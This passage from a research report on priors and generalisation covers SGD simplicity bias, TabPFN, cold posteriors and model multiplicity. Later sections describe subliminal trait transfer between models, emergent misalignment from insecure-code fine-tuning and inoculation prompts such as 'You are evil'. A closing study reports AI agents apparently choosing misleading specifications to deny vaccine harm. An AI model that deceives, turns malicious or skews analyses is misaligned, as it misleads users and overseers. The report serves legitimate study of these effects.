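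Widening the starting weights could also have harmed the optimiser directly. To check how much the prior alone explained, the researchers multiplied the prior probability of each level of complexity by the chance that the best functions at that level would fit the training data. For example, a function that is wrong on 10% of all inputs has a 0.9⁶⁴ chance, or about 1 in 850, of fitting 64 random examples. For both kinds of network, this calculation predicted quite well how complex the functions found by SGD were, so damage to the optimiser is a less likely explanation.

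On the standard image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, a wider spread and more layers also led to more errors. Mingard and colleagues could not calculate how well all the possible functions fit these data, so their argument for images rests on the resemblance to the small networks. They also could not make the preference for simplicity much stronger than usual. They expect that SGD adds useful biases of its own, and that these account for much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4.

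### Soft preferences over a flexible model class

Wilson makes the broader claim that designers don't need to restrict the model class at all. He recommends a class flexible enough to contain almost any function, combined with a "soft inductive bias" that favors some functions without ruling out the others. The 2025 experiments on binary functions support him on one point. The researchers discarded every solution above a chosen level of complexity. Raising that limit beyond the target's complexity steadily increased the random learner's errors but hardly affected the networks with a spread of 1.

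His main example is a polynomial, w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² and so on, with a penalty that grows with the power of x:

penalty = w₀² + γw₁² + γ²w₂² + γ³w₃² + …

where γ is a number above 1. The learner can use high powers, but they are expensive, so it should do so only when the data require them. Wilson compared polynomials of degree 2 and degree 15 with a penalised polynomial of degree 15. On three problems of different complexity and for all sizes of training set, the penalised one did as well as the others or better.

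How well this works depends on the details of the penalty. Suppose we fit polynomials up to degree 3 to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) from the start of this report. With γ = 2, the straight line has a penalty of 2, but a cubic through all three points has a penalty of about 0.87, because it replaces part of the linear term with small amounts of the other terms. For an input of 10, this cubic predicts −15.8. With γ = 100, the cubic with the lowest penalty predicts 9.6, close to the straight line's 10. Both penalties favor lower powers, but with only three data points, the choice between them can change the prediction greatly.

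Soft preferences have also worked for symmetries. Wilson cites experiments in which networks with a soft preference for rotational symmetry often did as well on molecules as networks with that symmetry built in. When the symmetry held only approximately, or not at all, the networks with the soft preference did much better.

He argues that a long-standing mathematical bound explains why large networks can generalise. Choose a prior P(h) over hypotheses before seeing n independent training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis h satisfies

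true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

The bound does not depend on the size of the model class. With 10,000 examples and 99% confidence, a hypothesis with a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ has a true error at most 6.1 percentage points above its training error. At 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ the margin is 18.7 points, and at 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ the bound is useless. In practice, researchers often compress the trained network and use a prior that gives smaller files more probability. The bound holds for any prior, including one that the network's training did not use, but a badly chosen prior makes it too loose to be useful.

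This does not explain why a suitable preference should be available. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* objects that a soft preference prevents overfitting only if it happens to suit the problem. Wilson would presumably reply that low complexity suits most real data, but that brings back the dispute about what counts as simple. The experiments on binary functions have the same difficulty, since Lempel-Ziv complexity depends on the order in which we list the 128 inputs. However, several measures agree, so the result is unlikely to depend on one arbitrary order.

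A preference for simplicity can also be wrong. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that problems engineers failed to solve for decades are unlikely to have trivial solutions. A simple rule that appears to solve one probably relies on a shortcut, a superficial feature that works in the training data and fails elsewhere. The paper suggests a prior against such rules. It uses a small network to detect them, because if a network that limited succeeds, the data probably contain a shortcut.

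Wilson points out that the preference for simplicity in Bayesian model comparison depends on the prior over the weights. Some Bayesians would say that Bayes' rule supplies this preference, so nobody needs to choose it. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) describes Occam's razor as objectively built into Bayesian model comparison. A flexible model has to spread its probability over many possible data sets, so it gives less to each. In a well-known textbook example, the comparison favours polynomials of intermediate degree, which Wilson attributes to a prior that treats all the coefficients alike. With a prior that shrinks the higher coefficients, the comparison could favour a polynomial of any degree.

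### A prior written as a program

An alternative is to write the prior down. The blog post *Advantages and Disadvantages of Bayesian Learning* explains why few people do so for complicated problems. They would have to specify a probability for every setting of the model, so most choose a convenient prior instead of one they believe. Even with the right prior, computing the posterior may be infeasible.

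TabPFN, a neural network for tabular data, avoids both difficulties. Its developers wrote a program that generates artificial tables, and this program is the prior. It starts each table from a random network of causes and effects (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025, *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*). It then passes random values through the network and picks some of the resulting quantities as columns and one as the target. TabPFN trained on about 130 million such tables. Given a new table, it reads the labelled rows and predicts the missing labels in a single pass, without changing its weights.

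This training approximates Bayes' rule for a mathematical reason. Let p be the exact Bayesian probabilities for a hidden label under the generator, given the rest of the table, and let q be the network's probabilities. If the loss is −log q for the correct label, then

average loss = average uncertainty in p + average KL divergence from p to q

The KL divergence measures how badly q approximates p and is zero when they are equal. The network cannot affect the first term, so it can lower the loss only by bringing q closer to p.

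Suppose we simulate many machines like those in the four-agent example and train a network to predict the fourth trial from the first three. After three occurrences, a perfectly trained network gives a fourth a probability of 4/23, as before, if we drew the machines' frequencies from Beta(1, 19), and 4/5 if we drew them from Beta(1, 1). When the real machines differ from the simulated ones, better training on the simulation only brings the network closer to the wrong answer. If the simulation almost never produces data like the real data, training hardly constrains the network's output on the real data, so that output need not even match the simulation's posterior.

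On real tables with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns, Hollmann and colleagues found that TabPFN outperformed in 2.8 seconds a combination of the strongest earlier methods tuned for four hours. This is good evidence that the generator's tables resemble many real ones, but the resemblance has limits. The first version, from 2022, did best on purely numerical tables and less well on tables with categories or missing values, so the developers made the later generator produce more of both. In *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (2024), Helli and colleagues made the causal relationships in the artificial tables change over time, and the resulting network handled real data with such changes better than the original did. *Real-TabPFN* (2025) reports that further training on real tables also improved predictions, which suggests that the artificial tables had left something out.

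### Bad prior, bad likelihood or bad approximation?

When an explicitly Bayesian system predicts badly, the prior is only one suspect. The likelihood, which is the probability that each hypothesis gives to the data, may also be wrong, or the calculation may be too inaccurate. Wenzel and colleagues (2020) met this problem in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* They sampled the weights of networks for classifying images and film reviews from the altered posterior

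posterior at temperature T ∝ [likelihood × prior]^(1/T)

At T = 1 this is Bayes' rule. A lower temperature concentrates the probability on the weights that already had the most. Wenzel and colleagues found that the networks at T = 1 predicted worse than networks trained with ordinary SGD, while "cold" posteriors with T well below 1 predicted better. This is surprising because predictions from Bayes' rule have the lowest possible expected log loss when the prior and likelihood are right and the calculation is exact.

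The example of the machines shows why it is hard to tell whether the prior or the likelihood was wrong. With the Beta(1, 1) prior and three occurrences in three trials, cooling to T = 1/2 turns the likelihood p³ into p⁶ and raises the event's probability from 4/5 to 7/8. If 7/8 turns out to be closer to the truth, one explanation is that the prior should have been Beta(4, 1), which also gives 7/8 under the ordinary rule. Another is that the likelihood should have counted each trial twice.

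The calculation could also be at fault. Suppose a program's random errors double the effective temperature. If we set T = 1, the program runs at T = 2 and gives 5/7. If we set T = 1/2, it runs at T = 1 and gives the correct Bayesian answer of 4/5. Cooling then improves the predictions even though the prior and likelihood were both right.

Such errors could realistically occur in neural networks. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that, under idealised conditions, the noise in SGD acts like a temperature, and only a temperature of 1 produces samples from the true posterior. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) finds that SGD with a constant step size keeps moving around the best solution, and that this movement approximates the posterior under suitable settings. With other settings, the spread will be too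 wide or too narrow.

Later research has found support for more than one explanation of why cooling helps. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov et al., 2021) used hundreds of specialised processors to calculate posteriors much more accurately, and found that cooling gave little benefit when data augmentation was left out. Augmentation makes the likelihood unclear, because an image and its mirrored copy are neither one observation nor two independent ones.

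Aitchison (2021), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, also blames the likelihood, but for a different reason. Benchmark curators often keep only images on which several annotators agree. If two annotators each choose a label with probability p, the chance that both choose it is p², so each label in the data set should get more weight than the usual likelihood gives it. In *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior in the Cold Posterior Effect*, Noci and colleagues (2021) produced the effect separately with artificial curation, augmentation and a bad prior, and they doubt that it has a single cause.

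Researchers can test the calculation separately by simulating data from the prior and the likelihood. If cooling improves the average log loss on these data, the calculation must be wrong. Separating the prior from the likelihood requires varied real data. For the machines, three failures in a row would distinguish the two explanations, because counting each trial twice would then give success on the next trial a probability of 1/8, while the Beta(4, 1) prior would give 1/2. A neural network's prior and likelihood can compensate for each other in far more ways, and a single benchmark may not contain the cases that would reveal the difference.

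## How differently do models trained on the same data behave?

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on the same photographs, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights. They also took BiT, a larger classifier pretrained on many more images, and fine-tuned it (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) 30 times. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

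| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Familiar objects in varied settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The runs scored about the same on ordinary photographs, which resemble the training data. The spread in scores between ResNet-50 runs was more than ten times as wide on pixelated photographs, and a run's score on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its score on the pixelated ones.

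D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source. They distinguish this from faults in the data. For example, doctors often draw on the skin around lesions that they suspect are cancerous, so a classifier trained on their photographs can do well by detecting ink. Every run would then tend to have the same defect. If the runs fail in different ways, the data did not fully determine the model's behavior, and the differences came from the random seed.

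D'Amour and colleagues also retrained two medical systems ten times each. The eye-disease detectors differed more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of them gave equally reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed for the new one. The skin-condition classifiers varied in accuracy on one skin type by more than sampling error would easily explain, although the team treats that result as exploratory.

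### Equally accurate models, different answers

Models can also disagree without any randomness in training. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives an example with 100 data points and two features, each present or absent. Each of the four combinations has 25 points, and the correct label is "yes" when exactly one feature is present. No linear classifier can represent this rule. The four best linear classifiers each get 75 points right, and each is wrong about a different combination. Any two of them disagree on 50 points, and the data give no reason to choose one over another.

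Models with nearly the same accuracy can give conflicting predictions, which Marx and colleagues call predictive multiplicity. They measured it on records from COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. The best linear classifier was wrong on 32.7% of the training records. Another classifier, with an error at most one percentage point higher, gave the opposite prediction for 17% of people. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on the choice of classifier within that margin. Across eight criminal-justice datasets, this share ranged from 4% to 53%.

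These figures come from an exact search through the linear classifiers, so luck in training cannot explain them. Marx and colleagues also fitted 1,100 classifiers that differed only in the penalty on their weights, which acts as a prior. Among those with competitive accuracy, the choice of classifier still affected the predictions for 10% of people.

Accuracy limits how often two models can disagree, because they can differ only where at least one of them is wrong. Two ResNet-50 runs, each wrong on 24.1% of ordinary photographs, could disagree on at most 48.2% of them and did disagree on 16%. They disagreed on 51% of the images of familiar objects in varied settings, but each run was wrong on about 74% of those images, so much more disagreement was possible.

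Comparing models only by their yes-or-no answers can also hide differences in the probabilities they assign. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) describes two models that give the same yes-or-no answers, but one puts a person's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40.0%. If the consequences of a decision justify acting only when the risk is above 25%, the two models lead to opposite choices for that person.

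### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a language model acquires a trait from data with no visible connection to it. They gave a "teacher" model an instruction such as "You love owls" and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers from its output and fine-tuned a "student" model on the resulting lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named owls more often than it had before fine-tuning.

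Two kinds of control help explain this result. Students trained on lists from a teacher without the instruction do not acquire the preference, so training on numbers is not enough to produce it. Cloud and colleagues also found no transfer between models with independently chosen starting weights, as Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) recount in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*.

Cloud and colleagues supported this with a theorem about a student and teacher that start from the same weights. Its idea is fairly simple. Suppose the student has weights θ and the teacher has θ + εd, where d is the direction of the change that gave the teacher its trait and ε is small. On any prompt, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about εJd, where the matrix J describes how the outputs respond to the weights. If the student takes a small gradient step to reduce the squared difference,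 its weights change by a positive multiple of JᵀJd. The component of this step along d is proportional to

d · JᵀJd = |Jd|²

which cannot be negative. To this approximation, the student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompts are about.

For example, suppose a model's output on number prompts is u + v and its tendency to name owls is u. Both weights start at 0. Fine-tuning raises the teacher's u to 1, so its output on number prompts also rises to 1. A student, also starting from 0, is then trained by gradient descent to match this output. Training raises both weights equally and stops at u = v = 1/2. The student now has half of the teacher's tendency to name owls, although its training data never mentioned them. The same training would leave u at 0 in a model whose output on number prompts depends on two other weights.

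Later experiments found that a shared base model makes transfer much stronger but is not necessary. Tang and colleagues tested small models from two open families, Pythia and OLMo, in versions with the same or different starting weights and pretraining data. They counted the students that gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them (percentage points) |
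|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different data | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo, different starting weights, same data | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
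| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row contains far more successes than chance would produce. The percentages cover many training settings, so they are not the odds for an ordinary run. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required so much training that it damaged the models' general language ability. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of its chosen numbers, pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage.

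The training method also affects how models trained on the same data behave. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) used LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The rank of this addition limits how complex it can be. Before training, 8.9% of a Qwen model's answers about its favourite animal mentioned wolves. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model whose favourite animal was the wolf, the figure was 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The rank 32 figure dropped to 12.9% when the researchers removed the standard system prompt (the instructions that come before a conversation) for testing.

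Nief and colleagues call the effect an artifact of LoRA because they found no transfer when they trained all the weights. But Tang and colleagues found transfer in a small Pythia model after training all the weights with plain SGD. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) had concluded in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that plain SGD could not transmit a trait to a language model. Tang and colleagues report that it can, but that it needs a much higher learning rate than Adam, a more elaborate optimiser.

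Blank and colleagues also suggest why some traits transfer and others do not. For each of 16 animals, they extracted a steering vector from the teacher. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers added to a model's activations, the intermediate results of its calculations. They added each vector to the base model, which had not been fine-tuned. Generally, the more often a vector made the model name the animal, the more strongly students later acquired the preference for it. For four animals, neither the vector nor training on the number lists had any effect. What a student can learn from the lists therefore seems to depend on what its base model already represents.

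The connection between the numbers and the animals may be largely accidental. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that adding the same random noise to the teacher's and student's weights strengthened transfer, while the noise itself hardly changed the model's preferences.

### Emergent misalignment

Training data can have an obvious meaning without showing how broadly a model should apply it. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code, and the models then gave harmful or malicious answers to unrelated questions, a result called emergent misalignment. The training examples fit both a narrow pattern, "write insecure code", and a general one, "behave badly". Experts surveyed before the result was known failed to predict that models would learn the general pattern.

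Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) investigated the reason in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*. They found that a model can learn the narrow pattern, but the general solution is more efficient and more stable. It has a lower training loss, even after allowing for the size of the weight change, and small disturbances to the weights harm it less. To obtain the narrow solution, the researchers added a KL penalty that discouraged changes in the model's other behaviour. A post about the work, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, reports that when they removed the penalty and continued training, the model returned to the general solution.

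A small example shows how a pretrained model could favour the general solution. Suppose the harmfulness of its medical answers is cg + m and that of its other answers is cg, where the weight g affects all answers, the weight m affects only medical ones, and c is a constant set by pretraining. Both weights start at 0, and the training data require cg + m = 1. Gradient descent ends at g = c/(c² + 1) and m = 1/(c² + 1). The harmfulness of the other answers rises to 0.9 if c = 3 but only to 0.1 if c = 1/3, although the medical examples are identical. When c = 3, changing g alone by 1/3 would also fit the data, as would changing m alone by 1, so the general solution requires a smaller change. The post does not explain why pretraining produces such a general notion of evil and makes it so easy to learn.

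The size of the effect depends on details that have little to do with this explanation. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) used 7,049 matched pieces of good and bad medical advice and varied only the training method, the LoRA rank or the model. It describes the resulting misalignment as rare but broad in content. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to reverse the effect almost immediately, but largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the lengths were equalised, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate also changes substantially when different judges score the same answers.

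### Inoculation prompting

An added instruction can change what a model learns from the same examples. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned models on insecure code while the system prompt told them "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Without that prompt, the trained models showed no emergent misalignment under ordinary conditions. (The instruction is itself part of the training input, so this experiment holds only the code examples fixed.)

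A plausible explanation is that the instruction already makes the bad behaviour likely, so the model has less to learn. With the usual loss, −log q, where q is the probability the model gives the training answer, the gradient that raises that answer's score is proportional to 1 − q. If the instruction raises q from 1% to 90%, 1 − q drops from 0.99 to 0.10.

If this explanation is right, an instruction should work better when it produces more of the unwanted behaviour before training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites earlier work that found this correlation. It also reports that many of its own instructions failed to produce the behaviour, possibly because the untrained model refused harmful requests. The best of ten rewordings was an instruction to play "a villainous and wicked advisor".

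A second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), describes a milder test, in which the training signal favoured answers that were both playful and brief. When the researchers asked for brevity during training, the model became almost as playful as one trained without the request, but hardly briefer. In some other cases, too strong an instruction made the requested trait rarer than before training.

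Inoculated models have still learned the unwanted behaviour. Tan and colleagues could easily bring it back with the prompt "You are evil". Even "You write secure code" brought back some of it, presumably because the prompt resembled the training context. A developer using this method would therefore have to test the model under many prompts, including harmless ones.

### Separating the prior from chance

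If researchers train only one model per setting, they cannot tell whether a difference comes from the prior or from chance. They need several runs with different seeds in each setting to compare the differences between settings with the spread within each one.

D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT, an early language model, five times with different seeds, then fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 models did about equally well, and their scores had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. The researchers then tested whether the models rated sentences about a profession as more similar to sentences about a man or a woman. The correlation between these associations and the real percentage of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models.

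The five pretrained versions differed by more than the fine-tuning seeds could explain. The reported statistics imply that the pretraining seed accounted for about 30% of the variance in this correlation and fine-tuning for the rest, although five versions allow only a rough estimate. The pretraining seed's effects arise by chance, but they become part of the prior for everyone who later fine-tunes the published weights.

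Tang and colleagues tested the influence of the starting weights more systematically. They took 13 checkpoints (copies of a model saved at successive stages of pretraining) and trained each one on numbers from teachers based on every checkpoint. For a given teacher, students from later checkpoints generally acquired more of its preference. A simple formula, with one factor for the teacher, one for the student and a correction for how close together they were in pretraining, explained 90–97% of the variation in held-out teacher-student pairs. Random variation between runs would be unlikely to produce such a regular pattern.

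Tang and colleagues found that the published Pythia models meant to have different starting weights did not use different seeds for those weights, so they had to train new models.

Nief and colleagues found that the seed used to generate the number lists mattered much more than the training seed. Two lists from the same teacher are therefore not equivalent, and if an experiment generates a new list for every run, we cannot attribute all the variation to training. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) also reports substantial variability in how strongly individual traits transfer.

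For emergent misalignment, most of the available evidence suggests that the prior, rather than chance, determines which solution a model learns. If chance selected among solutions that fit the training data equally well, a different training schedule should sometimes produce a better-behaved model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried several schedules for one narrow task and found no strong case of better behaviour at a similar or lower training loss. They could also use a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning to predict how misaligned its answers would be afterwards. But they tested the schedules on only one task, and a better-behaved solution might exist that none of them could reach.

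### Predicting behaviour before training

If much of the outcome depends on the base model and the data, we should be able to predict some of it before training. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) run the base model on the training examples, average its activations, and add a multiple of that average to its activations while it answers test questions. They then count how often the unwanted behaviour appears. For one model, this took about 450 seconds, while fine-tuning took 2,519 seconds.

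They tested the method on data that looked unrelated to four targets but carried a hidden preference for them. The table gives the percentage of Qwen3-14B's answers that named each target as a favourite.

| Target | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

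The method predicted the right direction in three of four cases and came within five percentage points in two. It greatly underestimated the rise for Reagan and predicted a rise for New York, where the rate fell sharply. The hidden preference probably did not cause that fall, because fine-tuning on ordinary data lowered the rate even further, to 0.8%. On a larger Qwen model, the method predicted 23.2% for pandas, but the actual rate was 63.4%.

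Wang and colleagues also tried to predict how often a model would comply with attempts to make it behave unsafely. The rate was 40.75% before training. After fine-tuning on insecure code it was 45.4%, close to the prediction of 44.85%. Fine-tuning on secure code raised it more, to 47.85%, while the prediction was 45.05%. The rate rose for these and two other data sets, as predicted, but a method that always predicted a rise would have done equally well on direction.

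The choice of multiple is another weakness. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and used "the best result" as the prediction. In the two safety tests for which they list the results at each value, they chose the multiple that gave the highest unsafe rate, although a smaller multiple would have given a more accurate prediction. If they always chose the highest rate, the method could never predict a fall in the unsafe rate, because a multiple of 0 leaves the model unchanged.

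The method also requires access to a model's activations, which companies rarely provide for proprietary models. Every example in the hidden-preference data sets came from a biased source. Wang and colleagues expect prediction to be harder when a training set mixes such examples with ordinary ones, but have not yet tested that case.

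## Do AI agents' prior beliefs change what they conclude from the same evidence?

Training leaves a language model with expectations about the world. These may affect how the model analyses new data when it works as an AI agent, writing and running code over many steps with little supervision. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, tested this by giving agents identical numbers under different labels. In the medical task, each agent received 20,000 synthetic health records and had to decide whether an exposure causes throat cancer. The records labelled the exposure as alcohol, a COVID-19 vaccine or "exposure X".

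The four agents were GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. None of them received a persona or a hint about the answer.

### Measuring the beliefs

Before the agents saw any data, Yang asked them which of two claims was more likely, such as that alcohol or vaccination increases the risk of throat cancer. Each subject had three claims, which make three pairs. With both orders of presentation, nine versions of the question and three phrasings of the claims, that gave 3 × 2 × 9 × 3 = 162 comparisons per subject. A Bradley–Terry model then gave each claim a strength θ, such that

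P(the agent chooses claim j over claim k) = exp(θⱼ) / (exp(θⱼ) + exp(θₖ))

The agents ranked the claims as Yang expected, except that GPT-5.6 Sol gave an attack by an unnamed state the lowest chance of success, below an attack by China on Taiwan.

These strengths measure how consistently an agent prefers one claim to another, not how probable it considers either. An agent could choose the first of two claims every time whether it gave them probabilities of 51% and 49% or 99% and 1%. The comparisons therefore show how an agent ranks claims better than they show how much its probabilities for them differ.

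### The same numbers under three labels

In each subject, one label fitted the agents' beliefs, one was neutral and one went against them. The correct answer was always yes.

| Subject | Label that fits the beliefs | Neutral label | Label that opposes them | Question | True answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Alcohol | Exposure X | COVID-19 vaccine | Does the exposure cause throat cancer? | Yes, with an odds ratio of about 1.8 to 1.9 |
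| Elections | Venezuela, 2024 | Country X | United States, 2024 | Did fraud shift the margin by more than 0.5 points? | Yes, by about 0.9 points |
| Geopolitics | Turkey against Cyprus | State A against State B | China against Taiwan | Is the attacker more likely than not to succeed? | Yes, with a probability of 58% |

Yang generated ten datasets per subject and ran each agent five times on every dataset under every label, which makes 1,800 runs.

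The datasets are designed to support several analyses with different answers. In the medical data, the correct specification (the statistical model and the variables it adjusts for) adjusts only for characteristics from before the exposure. A misleading one also adjusts for clinic visits and medicines during follow-up. If an exposure causes illness, and illness leads to more visits, then comparing only people with the same number of visits removes part of the harm from the estimate.

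Claude, Gemini and GLM usually found the harm when the exposure was alcohol and missed it when the exposure was a vaccine. GLM found it in all 50 alcohol runs but in 6 of the 50 vaccine runs. Results with the neutral label generally fell in between. The election and geopolitical tasks showed the same pattern, and the agents' numerical estimates moved in the same direction as their yes-or-no answers.

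GPT-5.6 Sol's yes-or-no answers barely changed with the label in medicine and geopolitics, but they did change in the election task. Its reasoning suggests that it often chose the analysis by a fixed rule, whatever the result.

Clearer instructions helped GLM, the only agent for which Yang reports this test. When the prompt stated that the target was the total causal effect, GLM found the harm in 28% of vaccine runs instead of 12%. When the data dictionary also made clear that the visits and medicines came after the exposure, the rate rose to 46%. The rate for alcohol stayed at 100%, so the gap between the two fell from 88 to 72 and then to 54 percentage points.

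### Bayesian or motivated reasoning?

An agent with a strong prior can reach a different conclusion from the same data just by following Bayes' rule. Yang uses "motivated reasoning" only for an agent that searches for or uses evidence selectively, in ways that favour the conclusion its prior supports. Bayesian updating and motivated reasoning can produce the same answer, so Yang also examined the code each agent ran.

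A second set of medical data reversed the true effect, so that the exposure was harmless. The correct specification showed no effect, and the misleading one falsely showed harm. If an agent adjusted for clinic visits in the vaccine runs because it believed visits play a different causal role for vaccines, it should do so in both sets of data. If it adjusted for them to get a particular result, its choice should reverse.

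The table gives the gap between the alcohol and vaccine runs in how often each agent reported harm, and how often it preferred the misleading specification.

| Agent | Gap, harmful exposure (points) | Misleading specification, alcohol / vaccine | Gap, harmless exposure (points) | Misleading specification, alcohol / vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84 | 6% / 66% | 24 | 0% / 0% |
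| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70 | 0% / 8% | 44 | 12% / 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 88 | 40% / 72% | 56 | 20% / 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | 0% / 0% | 6 | 0% / 0% |

Gemini's and GLM's preferences reversed, but Claude's did not, because it never preferred the misleading specification when the exposure was harmless. The agents showed a similar pattern in how long they kept working after first running the correct analysis. When the exposure was harmful, Claude ran an average of 4.5 further commands in the vaccine runs and 1.1 in the alcohol runs. When the exposure was harmless, it ran slightly more in the alcohol runs than in the vaccine runs.

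The choice of specification explains only part of the gaps. When the exposure was harmful, Gemini preferred the misleading specification in 8% of vaccine runs but must have denied the harm in at least 70%. In most of the runs where it denied the harm, it apparently did so despite having an estimate free of the misleading variables, as a Bayesian with a strong prior might.

Even the reversal doesn't rule out Bayesian reasoning. Suppose an agent thinks that exactly one of two specifications is valid, that each is equally likely to be the valid one, and that the invalid one has a 50% chance of showing harm. If specification A shows harm and B does not, Bayes' rule makes the probability that A is valid equal to the prior probability of harm. If that prior is 95% for alcohol and 5% for a vaccine, the agent should trust A for alcohol and B for the vaccine. If B shows harm and A does not, it should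 trust B for alcohol and A for the vaccine. A Bayesian also has good reason to check a surprising result more carefully.

This defence is weaker if the agent understands the data. The original data dictionary described the visits and medicines as follow-up measurements, so an agent had reason to distrust the misleading specification before seeing any result. If an agent initially favoured the correct specification by 99 to 1, it would still give that specification a probability of 84% after seeing it show vaccine harm, despite the 5% prior on harm. Yang calls the evidence for motivated reasoning "suggestive", which seems right.

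A model's utility function could also explain some of the results. If training penalized false claims of vaccine harm especially heavily, the model would need more evidence before making one, even with a neutral prior. The pairwise comparisons support the view that beliefs explain the results, but the same reluctance could affect those answers too.

With synthetic data, Yang could keep the numbers the same across labels and know the correct answer. But Yang designed the data so that reasonable-looking choices would lead to opposite answers, so the gaps between labels can't be used to estimate how often labels change conclusions in ordinary work. Each agent also worked in a single session, without a user who could question its choices. An agent can also be consistent across labels and still be wrong. When the exposure was harmless, GPT-5.6 Sol reported harm in 26% to 40% of runs, depending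 on the label.

### When is it right to use a prior?

Alcohol is an established cause of throat cancer, and there is no comparable evidence against COVID-19 vaccines. An analyst who knows this should require more evidence before blaming a vaccine than before blaming alcohol. Suppose the data are ten times as probable if the exposure is harmful as if it is not. A 90% prior probability of harm then rises to 99%, while a 2% prior rises to only 17%. Both results are correct given the background information behind each prior. The agents did badly on the vaccine data partly because Yang had planted an effect that real-world knowledge makes very unlikely.

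A sensible prior can still mislead a user who doesn't know the agent applied it. Yang points out that people often delegate an analysis to learn what a particular body of evidence shows. They may also expect the agent to have a different prior.

Another danger is counting the prior twice. In the example, the 2% prior gives the agent posterior odds of 10 to 49. A user with the same prior might mistake those odds for the strength of the evidence and multiply them by their own prior odds of 1 to 49. Their probability of harm would then fall to 0.4% instead of rising to 17%. An agent would prevent this mistake by reporting the strength of the evidence separately from its prior.

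### Other ways to find a model's prior

Yang's comparisons rely on asking a model directly about its beliefs. Another method, which psychologists developed for people, infers the prior from a series of guesses. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) applied it to GPT-4 in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*. The model sees some data and estimates a quantity, such as a proportion. A program uses that estimate to generate new data, the model makes another estimate, and so on. They ran 100 of these chains in each experiment.

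If the model draws each estimate at random from its posterior, the estimates eventually follow its prior. To see why, suppose an estimate θ already follows the prior p(θ). Data d generated from it have the probability p(d) that the model expects, and the next estimate θ′ then has probability

Σ p(d) × p(θ′ | d) = p(θ′)

where the sum runs over all possible data. The prior therefore reproduces itself from one round to the next.

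This method fails if the model always gives its single most probable answer, a possibility that *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) examines. The prospector on Mars from the opening section gave a 75% prior probability to two thirds of the rocks containing haematite, and 25% to half of them containing it. After one rock, two thirds is still the more probable frequency, whether or not that rock contains haematite. A prospector who always named the more probable frequency would therefore answer "two thirds" in every round, and the method would wrongly estimate the prior for two thirds as 100%.

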